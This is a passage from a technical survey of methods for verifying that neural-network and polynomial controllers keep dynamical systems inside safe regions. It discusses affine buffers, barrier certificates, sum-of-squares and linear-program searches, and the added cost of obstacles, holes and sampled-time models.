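| Wagons | 4 | 2 × 8 | 253 | 62 |
| Wagons | 6 | 2 × 8 | 1,937 | 384 |
| Wagons | 8 | 2 × 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 |

For the robot, using 16 times as many units produced about 15 times as many regions. This slow growth is plausible because the boundary of a flat region is a curve, and a straight line crosses the edge of a convex shape at most twice. The running time still grew about 160-fold. For the wagons, going from two to eight state variables increased the time about 270-fold, even though the network still had 16 hidden units.

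The algorithm compares every region with every face of the outer set and of each obstacle, so the number of comparisons is the number of regions times the total number of faces. If both of the robot's obstacles have four sides, the outer set and obstacles have 12 faces in total, and the largest network requires 22,020 comparisons. A third four-sided obstacle would add 7,340. In higher dimensions, each non-empty intersection can also have many corners to check.

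The method tests whether a given set is invariant but does not search for a smaller set if the test fails. The robot's safe region can be invariant because the network sets the velocity directly. For a machine with inertia, the full safe region is usually not invariant. For example, a pendulum near its limit and already moving outward will leave the region. The wagon experiment has the same problem. In its set, each position is between 0 and 1 and each speed is no greater than the position. A wagon at position 1 moving outward at speed 1 leaves this set whatever the controller does, so the experiment measures only running time.

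### Training a network to be easy to check

Training determines where a network bends, so it can keep the bends away from places that matter for safety. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) forces the network to be affine on a chosen polytope. The safety specification is a single linear limit, Cs ≤ d, where s is the state. The polytope is a buffer just inside that limit, where Cs lies between d − r and d. An extra constant in each layer keeps every unit either on throughout the buffer or off throughout it. The network can still bend outside the buffer.

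The method does not need the equations of motion. It needs a number ε that bounds how far the true rate of change of Cs in the buffer can differ from that of some affine model. The requirement is that Cs falls at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner of the buffer. The proof then has three steps:

1. At each corner, the affine model's rate is at most −ε, because it differs from the true rate by at most ε.
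2. Both the model and the network are affine on the buffer, so the model's rate is at most −ε throughout it.
3. The true rate is therefore at most 0 throughout the buffer.

Since Cs cannot rise inside the buffer, the state cannot cross it and break the limit. In discrete time, the buffer must also be wide enough that no single step can jump over it.

Bouvier and colleagues first tested the method on a cart with a pole, which has four state variables. The angular velocity must not be positive while the angle is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. The buffer has 16 corners, and the controller satisfied the condition at all of them after 1,180 training episodes. A standard network trained with the same procedure and penalties never satisfied the condition everywhere in the buffer.

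This specification is disjunctive because it also allows positive velocities when the angle is below 0.1. The buffer covers only angles between 0.1 and 0.2, so a pole falling outward at 0.09 radians can enter the forbidden states without crossing the buffer. The proof therefore holds only while the angle stays between 0.1 and 0.2.

The second test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm whose tip had to reach a target without entering a box, so the safe region has a hole. The table gives results from 500 episodes as percentages.

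| Training method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4 | 93.4 | 100 |
| POLICEd RL without a penalty for violations | 48.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| PPO-Barrier, which learns a safety certificate | 100 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| CPO, which limits expected violations | 2.0 | 2.0 | 89.9 |
| TD3, a standard method, with a penalty | 75.8 | 12.0 | 28.4 |

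An affine buffer makes the safety condition easy to check, but the second row shows that the buffer alone does not make a network safe. The network must still be trained to satisfy that condition. Bouvier and colleagues claim a 40 per cent margin in safe completions over the other methods, but their table shows a lead of only 7.2 percentage points over PPO-Barrier.

The 100 per cent figure comes from testing, so the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The theorem covers one linear limit, but the arm can approach the box from six sides. A single affine policy could push the tip away from all six, for example by moving it directly away from the centre of the box. Proving that it does so would require a separate condition for each face, and Bouvier and colleagues leave multiple limits to future work.

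The method has other restrictions. A box-shaped buffer has 1,024 corners for the arm's ten state variables and would have over a million for 20. The value of ε comes from sampled data, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. The command must also act directly on the rate of change of the limited quantity. For the pole, this allows a limit on angular velocity but not on the angle. In a follow-up, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr remove this last restriction by using the affine region to slow the system down before it reaches the limit. They tested this approach on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

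### Larger networks and faster searches

More recent tools still split the network into affine pieces but search them much faster. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett observe in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, first computes linear upper and lower bounds on the states the loop can reach. If these bounds are too loose to decide whether the specification holds, it splits the problem in two, either by treating the on and off cases of one ReLU unit separately or by dividing the range of a state variable. Graphics processors can then compute bounds for many subproblems at once.

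Akinwande and colleagues also handle nonlinear dynamics and report significant improvements over earlier tools. Their specifications consist of a goal set and a set of unsafe states for each time step, so the safe region does not have to be convex. However, the proof covers only a fixed number of steps.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, report a tool that lists the regions of a ReLU network over 150 times faster than competing tools. It starts from one region and crosses its faces to find the neighbours, and it can process different parts of the network's input space in parallel. The regions belong to a second network, which serves as a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory, so it can prove that the closed loop is stable. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural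 Barrier Certificates* similarly goes region by region to check a network that serves as a barrier certificate.

Hyperlyve tests whether the Lyapunov function is positive by evaluating it at the corners of each region. To test that the function never increases, it searches within each region, because checking the corners is not enough with the exact nonlinear dynamics. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the states of interest form a convex polytope, but the tests within each region do not depend on this and would also work on a set with holes if it were first cut into polytopes. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a Lyapunov function is coNP-complete, so the running time of even a faster search would grow exponentially in the worst case unless P = NP.

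## Barrier certificates and what has to be convex in them

The methods so far describe an invariant set by its inequalities or its corners. A barrier certificate describes it as the set of states where a single function B is at most 0. A small example whose safe region has a hole disproves the claim by Shi and colleagues that this approach also needs a convex safe region to keep the optimisation tractable.

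### Three conditions

Zhu and colleagues require three things of B:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state x.
3. B(x′) ≤ B(x) whenever the closed loop sends x to x′.

Along a trajectory, B starts at or below 0 and never rises, so it is never positive. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one.

In continuous time, the third condition becomes dB/dt ≤ 0, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. This rate is the sum, over all state variables, of the slope of B in each variable times that variable's rate of change. Calculating it requires only the equations of motion, not their solutions. Lewis, Zuliani and Soudjani (2023), in *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates*, see this as the main advantage over methods that compute the reachable states. The conditions are sufficient for safety but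 not necessary, so failing to find a certificate does not mean that the system is unsafe.

None of the three conditions depends on the shape of the safe region. Convexity could matter only in the search for B.

### Searching for the coefficients

Zhu and colleagues take B to be a polynomial with unknown coefficients. For the pendulum, a polynomial of degree four in η and ω has 15 of them:

B = c₀ + c₁η + c₂ω + c₃η² + c₄ηω + … + c₁₄ω⁴

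At any state, B is a linear function of the coefficients. For example, at η = 2 and ω = 1 it equals c₀ + 2c₁ + c₂ + 4c₃ + 2c₄ + … + c₁₄. Requiring B to be positive at this state puts one linear inequality on the coefficients. The other two conditions also give one linear inequality per state, because B(x′) − B(x) is linear in the coefficients. Any collection of linear inequalities defines a convex set, so the valid coefficients form a convex set no matter where the unsafe states are. An obstacle in the middle of the safe region adds more inequalities of the same kind.

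Zhu and colleagues call their certificates convex in this sense, and Lewis and colleagues also note that the name refers to the set of certificates. Shi and colleagues probably took the name to describe the safe region.

The search still faces infinitely many inequalities, one for each state. A sum-of-squares (SOS) program replaces them with a finite problem. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere. To show that B is positive only on an obstacle, where g(x) ≥ 0, the program looks for a polynomial σ such that

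B − σ·g = a sum of squares + a positive constant,

where σ is itself a sum of squares. On the obstacle, σ·g is at least 0, so B is positive. The multiplier σ does the same job as the weights in the polytope inclusion test, but it can vary with the state. Finding B and the multipliers together is a semidefinite program, a convex extension of linear programming in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues.

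*On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) sets out this encoding for starting and unsafe sets defined by polynomial inequalities that must all hold. These sets need not be convex. If the unsafe region is a union of several such sets, each needs its own positivity condition. The states outside the pendulum's safe square form a union of four half-planes, so they need four conditions. A square pillar is a single set defined by four inequalities, so it needs only one condition, with four multipliers.

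The theory requires the sets to be bounded, but not convex. On bounded sets, suitable multipliers exist for every strictly positive polynomial, although their degree may be high. On unbounded sets, they may not exist. An example from Wu and colleagues requires a proof that x ≥ 0 wherever x³ ≥ 0. This is true, but x cannot equal σ₀ + σ₁x³ for any sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁. Since σ₀ has even degree and σ₁x³ has odd degree of at least three, their leading terms cannot cancel to leave x. The multipliers don't exist here even though all the sets in the example are half-lines, which are convex.

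### A certificate for a ring

Consider a system with two state variables, and write s = x² + y² for the squared distance from the origin:

ẋ = x − y − x·s

ẏ = x + y − y·s

The system starts at a distance between 0.8 and 1.2 from the origin. Distances of 0.5 or less are unsafe, as are distances of 2 or more. The safe region and the set of starting states are therefore both rings.

Multiplying the first equation by 2x and the second by 2y and adding them gives ds/dt = 2s(1 − s). This pushes s towards 1 from both sides, so the state ends up circling the origin at distance 1. (Because it never has to come to rest, the example avoids the conflict between going round a hole and reaching a target.) A valid certificate is

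B = (s − 1)² − 0.4, with dB/dt = 2(s − 1)·2s(1 − s) = −4s(s − 1)².

The rate is never positive, so the third condition holds. For the starting states, s lies between 0.64 and 1.44, so B is at most −0.2064. In the hole, s is at most 0.25, so B is at least 0.1625. Beyond the outer wall, s is at least 4, so B is at least 8.6. The certified invariant set, where B ≤ 0, is a ring between distances 0.61 and 1.28.

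An SOS program could find this certificate because each condition has a proof in the required form. Multiplying out the brackets confirms each line of the table.

| Condition | Proof |
|---|---|
| B < 0 on the starting ring | −B = 2·(s − 0.64)(1.44 − s) + (s − 1.08)² + 0.0768 |
| B > 0 in the hole | B = 1.5·(0.25 − s) + (s − 0.25)² + 0.1625 |
| B > 0 beyond the outer wall | B = 6·(s − 4) + (s − 4)² + 8.6 |
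| B never rises | −dB/dt = (2x(s − 1))² + (2y(s − 1))² |

The proofs for the hole and the outer wall have the same form, a constant times the inequality that defines the unsafe set, plus a square, plus a positive constant. The hole adds one condition to the program but does not make the search non-convex.

A convex certified set could not prove this system safe. Any convex set that contains the starting ring also contains the hole, because line segments between opposite starting states cross the hole.

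Non-convex safe regions are not unusual in this literature. Lewis and colleagues illustrate convex barrier certificates with an example from earlier work, in which a system starts in one disc and must avoid another. The safe region, everything outside the second disc, is not convex. The certificate is a degree-four polynomial.

### An obstacle and an "or" in VRL's tests

VRL, the tool of Zhu and colleagues, uses this kind of SOS search. To test how well it adapts, they changed the operating conditions of four trained networks and built a new shield for each without retraining. The violations and interventions in the table are totals over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps.

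| Change | Violations by the network alone | Time to build the shield (s) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: added obstacle | 203 | 392 | 108,320 |

Only the car had an obstacle to avoid, yet its shield took less time to build than either pendulum shield. This shows that VRL can work with an obstacle, in this case using a single linear policy and a single certificate. The systems differ in other ways, so the build times do not isolate the obstacle's effect.

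The car's shield intervened in about 2 per cent of all decisions, far more often than the other shields. Zhu and colleagues had trained the network without the obstacle, so it probably kept steering towards the obstacle and the shield had to keep correcting it.

VRL can also join certificates with "or". If a linear policy is safe from only some of the starting states, the tool searches for another policy and certificate that work near an uncovered state, and repeats until the certified sets cover all the starting states. With two policies, the program uses the first where B₁ ≤ 0 and the second where B₁ > 0 and B₂ ≤ 0. The union of the two sets is invariant because each policy keeps the state in its own set. The union does not have to be convex or even connected.

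Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, with initial states in the box |x| ≤ 2.5, |y| ≤ 2. Substituting the box's corners into the two printed certificates shows that the first covers only the two left corners and the second only the two right corners. The main pendulum benchmark needed three policies, and the cart-pole needed four. The procedure finished for every system they tested, but in general it may never finish, because the tool can keep shrinking the area around an uncovered state without finding a safe policy.

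### Low degrees and ellipsoids

Convexity becomes a restriction when B is quadratic. The certified set, if bounded, is then an ellipsoid, which is convex and so cannot surround a hole.

Counting sign changes along a line gives a more general lower limit on the degree of B. A line through the centre of the ring example passes through the outer unsafe states, the starting ring, the hole, the starting ring again and the outer unsafe states again. B must therefore be positive, non-positive, positive, non-positive and positive in turn, so it crosses zero at least four times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros on a line unless it is zero along the whole line, so no certificate of degree two or three exists. Each further obstacle on the line with starting states on both sides raises the minimum degree by two. If the starting states all lie on one side of an obstacle, this argument doesn't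 apply, and a low degree may be enough.

A higher degree requires much more computation when there are many state variables. With 12 variables, a polynomial has 91 coefficients at degree two, 1,820 at degree four and 18,564 at degree six. Obstacles that require a higher degree can therefore make an SOS search impractical, even though the problem remains convex.

A low-degree barrier can also be too restrictive when the safe region is convex. Suppose the starting states and the safe region are boxes with the same centre, and the starting box takes up a fraction ρ of each variable's safe range. An ellipsoid fits between the two boxes only if ρ ≤ 1/√n, where n is the number of state variables. The limit is 71 per cent for two variables, 50 per cent for four and 25 per cent for 16. The 30-degree pendulum starts within 67 per cent of its safe range, so an ellipse just fits. To give a certificate,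 the ellipse would also have to meet the barrier condition on the dynamics.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the degree on three systems, allowing two hours for each search.

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None found | 22.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | None found | 24 s | 25.1 s |
| Platoon of eight cars | 172.9 s | 540.2 s | None found |

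The pendulum and the car needed more than an ellipsoid. The platoon has 16 state variables, so its polynomial has 153 coefficients at degree two and 735,471 at degree eight, which is why the last search ran out of time. Where a higher degree worked, the shield intervened less often because the certified set was larger. For the pendulum, going from degree four to eight reduced the interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. The higher degree also slowed the shield. For the car, the added running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent.

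### Weaker rules for how B may change

The third condition is stricter than safety requires. It forbids B from rising anywhere, even from −5 to −4, although only a rise from non-positive to positive would matter. Several papers relax the condition, and the way they do so determines whether the set of certificates stays convex.

*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013) replaces the condition dB/dt ≤ 0 with dB/dt ≤ λB for a fixed number λ. Along a trajectory, B is then at most its starting value times e^(λt), so if B starts non-positive, it stays non-positive. When λ is negative, B may still rise towards 0.

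For example, suppose x follows ẋ = −x, starts between −1 and 1, and must stay below 2. A simple candidate is B = x − 1.5. It fails the original condition because B rises whenever x is negative. It satisfies the condition with λ = −1, because dB/dt − λB = −x + (x − 1.5) = −1.5, which is negative.

For a fixed λ, the exponential condition is still linear in the coefficients of B, so the certificates still form a convex set. If λ were also unknown, the term λB would contain products of unknowns, and the condition would no longer be linear.

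Kong and colleagues describe their condition as less conservative than the original one. This is true where B is negative, but where B is positive, a negative λ makes the condition stricter, which can matter if the safe set has a hole. In the ring example, the origin is an equilibrium inside the hole, so dB/dt is 0 there. B is 0.6 at the origin, so λB is negative and the condition fails. Any other certificate would fail with a negative λ for the same reason, since B has to be positive in the hole.

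The solution is to apply the condition only outside the hole. This is enough in continuous time, because a trajectory has to cross the edge of the hole to enter it, and B is already positive on the edge. With λ = −1, the condition then has the proof

λB − dB/dt = 4(s − 1)²·(s − 0.25) + 0.4,

which is positive wherever s ≥ 0.25.

The 0.4 in this proof also protects against rounding errors. Under the original condition, dB/dt is exactly 0 on the circle s = 1, so there is no margin. If a solver returned (s − 1.001)² − 0.4 instead, B would rise slightly between s = 1 and s = 1.001, and the proof would be invalid. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, warn that numerical errors in semidefinite programs can produce false certificates, and they add an exact symbolic check.

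Dai and colleagues also generalise the condition to dB/dt ≤ ψ(B) for suitable functions ψ. Setting ψ = 0 gives the original condition, and ψ = λB gives the exponential one. They propose ψ = αB + βB² with a negative α, and find that a larger β allows more certificates. The averaging argument fails when β is positive, because the square of an average can be smaller than the average of the squares. They nevertheless present the general condition as preserving convexity.

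The weakest rule restricts dB/dt only where B = 0. Lewis and colleagues describe this as the non-convex condition, and a system with one state variable shows why. Suppose x starts below 0.5 and must stay below 3, and the closed loop makes x fall at x = 1 and x = 2 but rise at x = 1.5. Then B = x − 1 and B = x − 2 both pass, because x is falling where each of them is 0. Their average, x − 1.5, fails because x is rising where the average is 0.

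Whether the safe region is convex is independent of whether the set of certificates is convex. In this example only the safe region is convex, while in the ring example only the set of certificates is.

| Condition | Requirement | Is an average of certificates always a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere | Yes |
| Exponential | dB/dt ≤ λB everywhere, λ fixed | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | dB/dt ≤ αB + βB² everywhere | Yes if β ≤ 0, otherwise not guaranteed |
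| Boundary only | dB/dt < 0 where B = 0 | No |

The strict inequality in the last row is necessary. For example, if x moves right at speed 1 and B = x³, then dB/dt = 0 at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. A condition with "≤" would accept B, even though B goes from negative to positive as x passes through 0.

Shi and colleagues are right that the search can become intractable without convexity, if they mean convexity of the set of certificates. Kong and colleagues note that semidefinite programming can't solve the less conservative non-convex conditions. These conditions need much slower methods, such as SMT solvers, which decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula.

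### Searching with linear programs

Linear programs can also search for barrier certificates and usually run faster than SOS programs. Lewis and colleagues use linear programs for simple quantum systems, whose states are periodic. If B never rises along a trajectory that returns to its start, it must be constant along that trajectory. They therefore require dB/dt = 0. Every coefficient of the polynomial dB/dt must then be 0, which gives a set of linear equations in the coefficients of B.

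This method works when the safe region has a hole. If the ring system only rotated, with ẋ = −y and ẏ = x, then s would never change and the same B would have dB/dt = 0. But the method is useless for most controllers. If every trajectory settles at one equilibrium, a continuous function that is constant along each trajectory is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate starting states from unsafe ones.

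A more general approach uses Handelman's theorem. If a polynomial is strictly positive on a polytope, it is a sum of products of the polytope's inequalities, with non-negative weights. A linear program can find the weights once the engineer has chosen a maximum degree for the products. Suppose the hole in the ring example is a square pillar with |x| ≤ 0.3 and |y| ≤ 0.3. Let u = (0.3 − x)(0.3 + x) and v = (0.3 − y)(0.3 + y), both of which are non-negative on the pillar. Then

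B = (u + v)² + 1.64(u + v) + 0.2724,

so B is positive there.

The rule for dB/dt is harder to check this way because Handelman's theorem requires strict positivity and −dB/dt is 0 on the circle s = 1. The exponential condition with λ = −0.5 works because λB − dB/dt is at least 0.08 everywhere outside the pillar. The area outside the pillar is not a polytope, so the engineer has to cut it into convex pieces, for example four rectangles, and find weights for each. The engineer also has to cover the starting ring with polytopes. Each piece on which a linear program checks the conditions must be convex, but the safe region can be a union of such pieces.

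A piecewise-constant barrier divides the states into cells and gives each cell one number, instead of using a polynomial. The number must be at most 0 for cells containing starting states and at least 1 for cells containing unsafe states. Whenever a state in one cell can move to another cell, the second cell's number must be no larger than the first's. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the numbers however the cells are arranged.

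The earlier one-unit network, which sends x to 1.2 − |x|, has a simple barrier of this kind. The barrier equals 0 on the intervals [−1, −0.2] and [0.2, 1], and 1 on all unsafe states and the gap between the two intervals. The network maps both intervals into [0.2, 1], so the value never rises from 0 to 1, and the barrier certifies a set with two separate parts. The number of cells limits this method. With 100 intervals per variable, two state variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million.

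### Neural networks as barriers

A neural network can also represent B. With enough units, it can approximate almost any shape, including a set with many holes, without the engineer choosing a polynomial degree. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) cites non-convex safe sets as one reason researchers train networks for this purpose. Training is a non-convex problem even if the safe region is convex, so these methods do not benefit from a convex set of certificates. Training also does not prove that the network is a valid certificate, so a separate program has to check the trained network.

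Most of these papers reverse the sign of B, so the certified set is where B ≥ 0. Some check control barrier functions, which require that, at every state on the boundary of the certified set, some permitted command keeps the state inside. These functions do not assume a fixed controller.

Checking this takes care for a ReLU network because its gradient jumps where its linear pieces meet. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the certified set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 and the command can push the state only sideways. In the interior of each edge, a strong enough sideways push moves the state inwards. At the top corner, the state leaves the diamond whatever the command, because x₂ is rising and a push to either side moves the state out across one of the two edges that meet there. The diamond and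 the disc-shaped safe region around it are both convex, but a checker that tests only the interiors of the edges would still accept this false certificate.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check both the flat pieces and their intersections. One of their test systems is a drone that must avoid a tree trunk, so its safe region has a hole. The drone's state is its position in the plane and its heading. The check took 7 seconds for a network with 32 units in one layer, 185 seconds with 128 units, and 3.3 hours with two layers of 64. Two SMT solvers, dReal and Z3, did not finish within six hours on any of these networks. Checking a spacecraft with six state variables took up to 3.9 hours. Zhang and colleagues report that the running time depends most on the number of state variables.

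*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* avoids the intersections for systems with a fixed controller. It proves that the certified set is invariant exactly when, on every flat piece that forms part of the boundary, B is not falling along the trajectories. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It picks a state where B is positive and one where B is negative, then repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a flat piece on the boundary.
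2. It uses linear programs to find which sides of this piece the boundary crosses, moves to the neighbours there, and continues until it finds no new pieces.
3. It checks the condition on each piece. This takes a linear program if the system is linear, and nonlinear optimisation or an SMT solver otherwise.

The method settled all 24 certificates in the experiments, proving 17 correct and 7 false. The method of Zhang and colleagues settled only 5. For a system with three state variables and a network with 32 units, the new method took 5 seconds and the older one took 135. The largest case, with six state variables and two layers of 12 units, took 8.6 hours.

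This algorithm does not require the certified set to be convex, but its second step reaches every piece only if the set's boundary is connected, which the paper assumes. A ring has two separate boundaries, an inner and an outer circle. A search that starts on the outer circle would never reach the inner one, so it could miss a fault beside the hole. The test on each piece remains valid, and an engineer could fix the search by running it twice, once from a segment that ends in the hole and once from a segment that ends beyond the outer circle.

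Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of following the boundary, and compute linear upper and lower bounds on B, its slopes and the dynamics in each one. The bounds must show that B is negative in unsafe areas, and that in safe areas either B is negative or some command satisfies the exponential condition. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. A hole only changes which test applies to which simplices.

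One of the six benchmarks has such a hole, a disc of radius 0.3 inside a rectangle. The method verified all six. On two others, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. It also took 145 seconds to verify a network with three layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, on which dReal ran out of time. The slowest benchmark required 36 minutes and about three million simplices.

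## What holes and separate regions cost

Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and barrier certificates can all check a safe region that has a hole. The hole still reduces the set of starting states that an engineer can prove safe, because it rules out every state from which the closed loop would later enter the hole. A tool that accepts only convex regions can prove far fewer starting states safe than one that handles the hole directly. In continuous time, a hole also makes some goals impossible for every continuous controller, including every ReLU network.

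### One obstacle, eight forbidden patches

In the octagon example, each step turns the state by 45° and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length, and the maximal admissible set has an area of 3.63. Adding a square obstacle of half-width 0.1, centred at (0.6, 0), to the safe square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 removes 1 per cent of the safe square's area.

The states that enter the obstacle after exactly k steps form an enlarged copy of it. Each step back in time rotates the copy 45° clockwise about the origin and multiplies its size and its distance from the origin by 1/0.9. The octagon's edge is 1 unit from the origin along the axes and 1.11 units along the diagonals.

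| Steps until the collision | Direction from the origin | Distance of the near and far sides | Area removed from the octagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.040 |
| 1 | −45° | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.049 |
| 2 | −90° | 0.62 to 0.86 | 0.061 |
| 3 | −135° | 0.69 to 0.96 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 180° | 0.76 to 1.07 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 135° | 0.85 to 1.19 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 90° | 0.94 to 1.32 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 45° | 1.05 to 1.46 | 0.027 |

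The first four patches are holes inside the octagon, and the next four cut into its edge. All later copies lie outside it. The eight patches do not overlap, so they remove a total area of 0.44, about 11 times that of the obstacle, and leave a maximal admissible set of area 3.20.

A loop that settles more slowly has more chances to hit the obstacle. With a shrinking factor of 0.99, 70 copies of the obstacle reach into the octagon and merge into eight channels that run out to the edge. The octagon is slightly smaller, with an area of 3.35, and the channels reduce that area to 2.21, a loss of 34 per cent instead of 12. The state returns to the same direction every eight steps. With a factor of 0.9, it comes back at 43 per cent of its earlier distance, which can carry it past the obstacle. With 0.99, it comes back at 92 per cent, so it cannot skip an obstacle whose near side is 71 per cent as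 far out as its far side.

### Keeping only a convex part

When a tool needs a convex region, the usual approach is to cut off the obstacle and everything behind it. Any convex set that misses the obstacle lies on one side of some straight line, with the obstacle on the other. The line x₁ = 0.5 keeps the most area, but it discards 25 per cent of the square to avoid an obstacle that covers 1 per cent.

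Accounting for the loop increases the loss, because the state must then satisfy x₁ ≤ 0.5 at every later step. The preimages of this limit trim the set on all sides, leaving a seven-sided polygon of area 1.70, a little over half of the truly safe area of 3.20. No other convex invariant set in this example has a larger area. Tilting the cut only rotates and rescales the polygon, whose area is proportional to the square of the distance between the cut and the equilibrium. That distance cannot exceed 0.5, the distance from the equilibrium to the obstacle.

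Without the obstacle, the restriction would cost nothing, because the maximal admissible set is then convex anyway.

Running the tool separately on convex pieces doesn't recover the loss either. If an engineer cuts the square into four rectangles around the obstacle, only the left one contains the equilibrium. Every trajectory that starts in one of the other three eventually leaves that rectangle, so the tool returns an empty set for each of them. A useful method has to follow trajectories from one piece into the next. *Maximal closed loop admissible set for linear systems with non-convex polyhedral constraints* (Pérez Soler, Ariño Latorre and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem for limits that form a union of convex polyhedra.

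The loss depends on the obstacle's position and hardly at all on its size. If the obstacle is at the centre of a box, a convex region loses at least half of the volume, however small the obstacle is and in any number of dimensions. This is because a convex set that excludes the centre lies on one side of a hyperplane through the centre, and by symmetry every such hyperplane halves the box. Several obstacles increase the loss. For example, adding a second small square at (−0.6, 0) leaves at most half of the original square for a convex region, although the two obstacles together cover only 2 per cent of it.

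### An obstacle around the resting point

An obstacle around the equilibrium leaves no safe starting states, as with the pendulum whose sensor fails near the vertical. A better proof method would not help, because the controller is unsafe. *Control of linear systems with non-convex constraints* handles obstacles that contain the origin by replacing the natural equilibrium with one that the constraints allow, possibly on the edge of the obstacle.

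For the pendulum, a new controller could hold the rod at 6° with a constant push against gravity. Holding it at exactly 5° would also satisfy the specification but leave no room for error. The new equilibrium helps only states on its own side of the strip. A rod at −10° cannot reach 6° without passing through forbidden angles, so it needs another controller that holds it at, for example, −6°.

Some specifications, such as a minimum airspeed, rule out every resting point. The controller must then settle the system into a repeated motion, like the circling in the ring example.

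### Separate regions and jumps between samples

In continuous time, a trajectory cannot move between disconnected parts of a safe region without crossing the unsafe gap. Each part can therefore be verified separately, so ten parts need ten proofs, with no combinations to consider. But a single stable controller with one equilibrium works for only one part, because states in the other parts cannot reach that equilibrium safely.

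A model that checks safety only at sampled times can step over an unsafe region. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s advances 2 m per step in a model with 0.1-second steps. If the car starts at 0 m and an obstacle occupies 10.5 to 11.5 m, the model places the car at 10 m and then at 12 m. Both positions are safe, so the proof succeeds even though the car hits the obstacle. The obstacle is half as long as a step, so the model misses the collision for half of all starting positions.

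One of the earlier examples contains such a jump. With the controller u = 1.2 − 2x and states between 0.4 and 0.5 forbidden, the model alternates between 0.3 and 0.9, and the algorithm correctly counts both states as safe. But if x is the position of a physical object, the object passes through the forbidden region at every step.

The risk that the state jumps across a gap depends on how far it moves in one step compared with the gap's width. For the pendulum with the faulty sensor, the strip is 10° wide and the angle changes by at most 0.3° per step, so the state cannot jump across it. Shorter steps help with the car, but they are not enough in a plane, because a path can clip the corner of an obstacle between two samples, however close together they are.

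A reliable remedy is to enlarge the obstacle on every side by half the distance the car can travel in a step, here 1 m. Every point on the path is within 1 m of the sample before or after it, so if the car touches the real obstacle between samples, at least one sample lies in the enlarged obstacle and the proof fails, as it should. The drawback is that an obstacle 1 m long becomes 3 m long. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it would grow to only 1.2 m, but the same journey would take ten times as many steps. An engineer can also check the whole path between samples or use a continuous-time method such as a barrier certificate.

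The state can violate convex limits between samples too. Suppose the octagon loop samples a smooth spiral. From the octagon's corner at (0.571, 1), the state has x₂ = 1 at the start and again one step later, but in between x₂ rises to 1.084, outside the square. Schulze Darup and Mönnigmann, in *Computation of the Largest Constraint Admissible Set for Linear Continuous-Time Systems*, note that the sampled set is generally too large. They shrink it towards the equilibrium by a fraction ε and choose steps so short that the state cannot cross the resulting margin between samples.

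Their rule is conservative. For the octagon, shrinking the set by 8 per cent is enough without changing the step, but the rule with ε = 10 per cent requires steps about a tenth as long.

The proof also relies on convexity. Shrinking a convex set towards the equilibrium leaves a margin along its whole boundary. If the set has a hole, shrinking does not leave a margin all the way around the hole, because the hole also moves towards the equilibrium. A 10 per cent shrink would move the obstacle in the octagon from 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.7 to 0.45 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.63. The state (0.64, 0) would then count as safe, even though it is inside the real obstacle. An engineer should shrink only the outer limits and enlarge the obstacles.

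The sampled model also underestimates how many starting states reach the obstacle. Of all states within distance 1 of the origin, about 12 per cent enter the obstacle at some step of the sampled loop, but about 29 per cent enter it along the smooth spiral. Those 29 per cent form a single curved band that begins at the obstacle and winds outwards to the edge of the region.

### Why a continuous controller cannot clear an obstacle from every side

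A different controller could narrow this band, but no continuous controller can remove it. Suppose a controller is meant to keep every state around a pillar safe and bring them all to one target. We can choose starting states that form a closed loop around the pillar.

1. Under a continuous controller with unique trajectories, states that start close together stay close together over any fixed time. The band may stretch as it moves, but it does not tear.
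2. If the target is stable and attracts every state on the band, then after some finite time the whole band lies in a small disc around the target, away from the pillar.
3. In a plane, a band that surrounds a pillar cannot get free without crossing it.

At least one state on the band must therefore hit the pillar or fail to reach the target.

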